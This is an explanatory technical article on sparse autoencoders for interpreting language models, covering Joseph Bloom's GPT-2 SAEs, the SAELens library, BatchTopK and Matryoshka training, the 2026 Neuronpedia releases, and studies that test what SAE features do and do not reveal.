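On Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, an SAE that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2 2B has a CE score of 99%. Using it raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which increases perplexity by about 12%. The CE scores that correspond to the 12% and 58% increases differ by less than four points, though the comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

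### From Bloom's training code to SAELens

Bloom's MATS training code became the SAELens library. Its early documentation, Bloom and David Chanin's *SAELens Training* (2024), was under Bloom's own account, and the current version is under Decode Research's. PyPI's *SAE Lens* page lists Bloom and Chanin as maintainers, though Chanin now does most of the work on the library. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, by Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (January 2026), describes SAELens as Decode's library, "actively developed by David Chanin".

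The code for loading one of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs is short:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",
)
f = sae.encode(x)
x_hat = sae.decode(f)
```

The release is the whole set of SAEs, and the ID selects the one for the residual stream entering layer 8. The user supplies x, one or more GPT-2 activation vectors, and gets back the feature activations and the reconstruction.

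Decode Research's SAELens library was originally closely tied to TransformerLens, a package for inspecting language models. The documentation for version 6 explains how to use it with activations from any PyTorch model. The same call loads SAEs from other groups, including Google DeepMind's, and users can write converters for formats that the library does not recognise. These changes have left some older instructions out of date. For example, the loading code on the Gemma 2B card uses a class that the library has since replaced, and a note there directs readers to newer tutorials.

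### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

In 2025 Chanin used computing time left over at the end of his own MATS programme to train SAEs for nearly every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and for the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Neuronpedia lists them as "A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs". Each has 32,768 features and was trained on 750 million tokens from the Pile. They differ from Bloom's SAEs in two ways. One controls how many features fire, and the other controls which concepts those features represent.

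Bloom's L1 penalty turns some features off and weakens those that stay on. Suppose one feature, whose direction has length 1, should fire with strength *a*. Training chooses the activation f that minimises (*a* − f)² + λf, which is f = *a* − λ/2. The feature is therefore too weak by λ/2, whatever the value of *a*. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe still listed this shrinkage as something to improve.

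BatchTopK training has no such penalty. For a batch of tokens, the SAE computes every feature's activation, keeps the largest ones across the batch and sets the rest to zero. With a target of 40 features per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps 163,840 activations. A simple token might use 10 of them and a complicated one 100. The researcher sets the average directly instead of searching for an L1 coefficient that produces it. After training, there may be no batch to compare, so the SAE keeps any activation above a fixed threshold. Chanin chose an average of 40 for Gemma 2 2B and 60 for Gemma 2 9B.

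Matryoshka training addresses a problem called feature absorption. For example, an SAE might have one feature for prepositions and another for the word "during", with directions at right angles and of length 1. To represent "during" accurately, both features must be active at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. But the SAE can tilt the "during" feature so that its direction also includes the preposition direction. That feature then reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, or about 1.41, while the preposition feature stays off. Training encourages this whether it uses an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of active features. The preposition feature then has unexplained gaps, which could badly mislead someone using it to detect prepositions.

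A Matryoshka SAE orders its features and trains groups of increasing size to each reconstruct the activation. Chanin's groups contain the first 128 features, then the first 512, 2,048, 8,192 and all 32,768. The training loss adds up the squared errors of the five reconstructions. Suppose the preposition feature is among the first 128 and the "during" feature is not. If the preposition feature fires, the first group's squared error is 1, because only the "during" part is missing. If it stays off, the error is 2, so keeping the general feature on now reduces this part of the loss.

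The first two groups each have far fewer features than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Chanin made them this small to study the features that fire most often, which should end up in these groups. He found that one of the first 128 features at layer 12 responded "very noisily" to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Researchers usually regard features that fire this often as a nuisance, but he expected more of them to be meaningful in Matryoshka SAEs.

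Small groups cause another problem, which Chanin calls feature hedging. If an SAE has too few features for several concepts that tend to occur together, it mixes them into one feature. In toy models, hedging and absorption pulled the encoder in opposite directions. Chanin therefore let the errors of the larger groups also influence the early features, hoping that the two effects would partly cancel. He did not optimise the settings much. The SAEs explain between 72% and 92% of the variance for Gemma 2 2B, and between 68% and 94% for Gemma 2 9B.

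*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Matryoshka training. It compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual proxies, which measure how well an SAE trades accuracy against sparsity, but much better on tests of disentanglement, which check whether different concepts have separate features. Their advantage on these tests grew with the size of the SAE. More generally, better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better practical results, so the CE scores and L0 figures for Bloom's SAEs are limited evidence of how well those SAEs work in practice.

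Bloom, Lin and Chanin are among the benchmark's fifteen authors, so it is not an independent assessment of Decode's choices. It is still evidence for Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind also adopted for the SAEs in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

### The 2026 releases

By June 2026, Neuronpedia had added SAEs for fourteen more models, which Lin and Chanin (2026) list in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. The list is under the heading "David Chanin & Decode", but other people trained the SAEs for eight of the models. Lin and Chanin credited them in a post from the previous month, *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

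| Model | Layer | Features | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 17 | 65k | Chanin and Decode |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 21 | 65k | Chanin and Decode |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 131k | Chanin and Decode |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16 | 65k | Chanin and Decode |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 11 | 65k | Chanin and Decode |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15 | 65k | Chanin and Decode |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 14 | 65k | Adam Karvonen |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18 | 65k | Adam Karvonen |
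| Qwen 3 14B | 20 | 65k | Adam Karvonen |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 | 65k | Adam Karvonen |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 131k | Bartosz Cywiński |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 11 | 32k | Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B Base | 15 | 64k | Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 31 | 80k | Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) |

The Gemma models come from Google, the Qwen models from Alibaba and the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. All six of Decode's own SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, while Karvonen's and Cywiński's use BatchTopK without Matryoshka's nested groups. Modal, a cloud computing company, donated the computing time for Decode's two Qwen SAEs.

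These models are far closer than GPT-2 to the ones people use, but Decode's newer SAEs come with less documentation. Bloom had published the L0, the share of live features and the loss for every layer of GPT-2. The card for Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* has only three SAE names and loading instructions, with no accuracy figures or training data. The names show that the SAEs use BatchTopK and Matryoshka training with an average of 100 active features.

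The dashboards for Gemma 4 31B also draw on less text than those for GPT-2. Neuronpedia made them from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, compared with 3.1 million for Bloom's set. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 21 times. Lin and Chanin wrote that all fourteen SAEs have machine-written explanations, but feature 131,024 of this SAE has none. The last features in a Matryoshka SAE should be among the rarest, so the sample may not have contained enough examples of feature 131,024.

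In May, Lin and Chanin reported trying another way to explain features. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are language models that translate an activation vector directly into English. Decode gave one the direction of an SAE feature in place of a real activation, and sometimes got a description that matched the texts that most strongly activate the feature. Lin and Chanin said they had "no idea why" this worked and asked for someone to test it properly.

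Neuronpedia shows only one layer for each of the fourteen models, usually near the middle. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, that is one layer of 24. With Bloom's GPT-2 set, a researcher can look for related features at every layer and trace where a concept first appears, which isn't possible with a single SAE. Weights exist for more layers than the site displays. Decode's Olmo 3 7B repository also has SAEs for layers 4 and 28, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page in the SAELens documentation lists Qwen-Scope SAEs layer by layer, each with 81,920 features. Researchers can load these, but have to make their own dashboards for the layers Neuronpedia leaves out.

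## What have researchers learned by using these autoencoders?

Each SAE feature has a single direction, so only its strength can vary. Some concepts seem to fit this poorly. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and no straight line can reproduce that. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs to search for concepts that the model stores in two or more dimensions.

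### Circles for days, months and years

Two unrelated features plotted against each other also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a strict definition. They excluded quantities that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, and alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation of its axes turns it into either of these. Real activations rarely fit such a definition exactly, so they gave each two-dimensional cloud of points f two scores:

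S = min I(a; b)

M = max P(|v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the mutual information between the two axes, a and b, at the rotation that makes it smallest. It is zero if knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. M is the largest share of the points that fit inside a narrow band, where v sets the band's angle and c sets its position. Alternatives that never occur together give a high M, because the points for one of them all lie along a line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

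SAEs tend to store a circle in a recognisable way. With only two features, an SAE would need both for almost every point. With many features spaced around the circle, it needs only a few at a time, which the sparsity penalty rewards. Neighbouring features then have similar directions, and this suggests a search method:

1. Sort the roughly 25,000 features of Bloom's layer-7 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions.
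2. Run text through GPT-2 and rebuild the activations from one cluster's features alone.
3. Plot the rebuilt vectors along the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes.

Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the clusters and found three striking ones, in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th, so the scores agree fairly well with what people noticed by eye.

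A circle in a plot might play no part in what the model does. To test that, they used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", but GPT-2 cannot do this arithmetic:

| Correct answers | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

They therefore ran the causal tests on the two larger models. They moved the representation of the day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping the whole activation. They also trained their own SAEs for Mistral. The plane that clustering found at layer 8 worked nearly as well as a circle fitted directly to the task. It also worked two layers earlier, where the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

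There is therefore good evidence that Mistral and Llama use these circles, but the evidence for GPT-2 is only geometric. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few. Their method may miss some, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### Does a larger SAE find the same features?

In a toy experiment, Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten features on points from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, and no set of positions was more natural than another. This casts some doubt on the hope, raised by Bricken and colleagues, that a large enough SAE would find a model's "true features".

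Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Bloom and Curt Tigges, both then at Decode Research, were co-authors. The study used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the same range of widths as Bloom's feature-splitting series, and two of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

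To test completeness, the researchers added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the smaller SAE already covers that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error rises. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a GPT-2 feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Before adding the other features, they removed the matching ones from the smaller SAE.

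They went from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps this way. On average, both adding novel features and swapping similar ones reduced the error. The smaller SAEs had therefore missed some information and described other information too coarsely. However, the number of features that count as novel depends on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs after exploring the data.

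Some features in a large SAE resembled several features in a small SAE at once, whereas feature splitting would predict that each is a narrower version of just one. Suppose a model represents 20 colours and 30 shapes. An SAE could represent each coloured shape with two of 50 features, one for its colour and one for its shape, or with one of 600 features, such as "blue square". The second option is sparser, so training favours it once the SAE is large enough, although the 600 features contain no information that the 50 lacked.

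Leask and colleagues then trained "meta-SAEs", whose inputs are the feature directions of another SAE. One of these split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts also resembled features in smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that wide SAEs learn combinations, but it doesn't show that the parts are canonical. A meta-SAE is also an SAE whose size somebody had to choose, so the same question applies to its features.

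The problem comes from rewarding sparsity, so it isn't unique to Bloom's training method. Matryoshka training lessens it by requiring small groups of features to reconstruct the model's activations without the other features, but researchers still have to choose the group sizes. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Errors that do more harm than noise

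The SAEs' features leave out part of each activation. In a March 2024 study, Wes Gurnee tested whether this omission is harmless. Gurnee ran Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, so the context-length failure can't explain the results. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance between the original and the SAE's reconstruction, picked a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared how much each replacement changed GPT-2's predictions.

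Wes Gurnee found that the SAE's reconstructions changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, depending on the layer. He measured the change with KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after. The gap remained when he altered only one token, so it did not come from errors building up across a passage. Shrinkage of the feature activations did not explain it either. SAEs that other researchers had trained on GPT-2's attention layers did better, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of random errors, but replacing one attention layer's output is a much smaller change than replacing the whole residual stream.

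A random point may be too easy a comparison. GPT-2's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, while a purely random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, including many that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the test with random errors that follow the activations' pattern of variation. It confirmed Gurnee's original result, but the new errors generally changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6 but differed considerably at other layers, so the choice of random error explains much, but not all, of the gap Gurnee found.

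SAE errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that extra width alone will not remove the errors.

How an SAE is trained also affects how much it increases the language model's loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a newer design that can start from an already trained SAE, and uses Bloom's twelve SAEs for its GPT-2 experiments. In its tests on a different group of SAEs, starting from a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 features halved the added loss, from 0.406 to 0.203, at a similar sparsity. Some of the loss added by older SAEs like Bloom's is therefore probably avoidable.

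### The cryptographic keys feature

If features correspond to steps in a model's reasoning, they should help explain its mistakes. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested this idea in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, using Bloom's layer-8 SAE and indirect object identification, a standard task for GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

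Researchers generated 300 prompts with varying names, places and objects, and GPT-2 got 239 right. For each prompt, they averaged the feature activations over the last three tokens, then looked for features whose averages differed between successes and failures. After a strict correction for testing 24,576 features, 146 still differed significantly. The largest difference was in feature 17,491, which had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia's explanation for this feature is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts".

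The feature fired on the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of those prompts, but only 19 of the other 255. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first believed that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which then disrupts the model's handling of the names. They then ran three checks.

In the first test, they removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 prompts should have risen, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. In the second test, they trained simple classifiers to predict failure from different inputs. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

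| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 | 0.839 |
| The 100 features that differed most | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The 768 numbers of the raw activation | 0.929 |

The SAE added no predictive power. The single feature predicted failures no better than checking whether the prompt contains the word "keys". That check would catch 42 of the 61 failures, with 3 false alarms among the 239 successes, for an AUC of 0.838. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", the three averaged tokens include "keys", so a feature that recognises the word was bound to stand out.

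The third check used prompts generated from five random seeds. GPT-2 failed between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts with every seed, but feature 17,491 ranked first with only one. Changing one object in the sentence does sharply lower GPT-2's score, but the feature does not explain why.

The scoring may be part of the reason. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as failed if the first word of the continuation was not the right name. "The keys to the house" is a common phrase, so GPT-2 may often have continued with "the", which would be a sensible continuation rather than an error about the names.

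Removing one feature at one layer is also a narrow test, because several features together might cause the failures, or the damage might happen before layer 8. The study is still a useful warning about Neuronpedia's explanations, because the one it tested described the feature accurately enough but would have led readers to the wrong conclusion about the model.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

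Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether the features of four public SAEs can separate the country a city is in from the continent it is in. For each SAE, they learned which features to replace to change the country without changing the continent, or the reverse. After a successful edit, GPT-2 might place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

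The SAEs struggled to match a baseline that used individual neurons. None came close to distributed alignment search, which learns directions specifically for the task and served as an upper limit. That limit is demanding because the SAEs weren't trained for the task, but neither were the neurons. Part of the problem might be that some features combine several concepts. A feature for "French city" would probably represent both France and Europe, so replacing it would change both.

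Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result when detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse than ordinary linear classifiers on the raw activations, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. In March 2025 the team said it would make basic SAE research a lower priority, but it still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. These decisions are compatible because the team had tested SAEs on detecting something it had already defined and had data for. Researchers can also use SAEs to look for things nobody has defined yet, and a public set saves them from having to train their own.

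### Are there better units?

People may be able to interpret a feature that the model does not use. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a test on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, SAEs trained on these models got explanation and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the ordinary Pythia models. The test compared average scores, so individual features may still reflect something a model learned, but a high average for a set of SAEs is weak evidence that their features do.

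Older and simpler methods can produce readable units too. *ICA Lens* (2026), by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues, uses independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method. Activations measured along a random direction roughly follow a bell curve. ICA searches for directions where they don't, typically because most values are small and a few are very large. It can't find more directions than the activation has numbers, which is 768 for GPT-2 small.

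Annotators labelled 150 randomly chosen directions from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert wrote new prompts to test those 127, fully supported 121 and partly supported the other six. Many of the directions had only a loose counterpart among sparse autoencoder features.

On two of SAEBench's tests, ICA did about as well as public SAEs at identifying topics from a few features. It was better at removing one topic without disturbing others when the edit changed few features, but the SAEs caught up as the edits grew. *ICA Lens* warns against relying on the removal test alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin that found the test sensitive to its settings. The GPT-2 comparison is weak evidence about Bloom's SAEs, because the layer-10 SAE in one of its examples has a feature numbered 29,658, and Bloom's have only 24,576 features.

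In November 2026 several researchers went further and defended neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges (by then at the interpretability company Goodfire), Kowal and colleagues (2026) present neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. According to Cammarata, later improvements in architecture make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

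Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain how a neuron can look confusing and still have a clear role. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

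This weakens the original argument for SAEs, which relied on neurons responding to unrelated things. But it does not show that Bloom's features are wrong, because his SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. A readable account of each neuron does not by itself give a short description of that total. The neurons in both new language-model studies have a gate, a second input that controls whether the neuron passes on its signal. The results may not carry over to GPT-2 small, the model for which Bloom trained his first SAEs, because its neurons have no gate.
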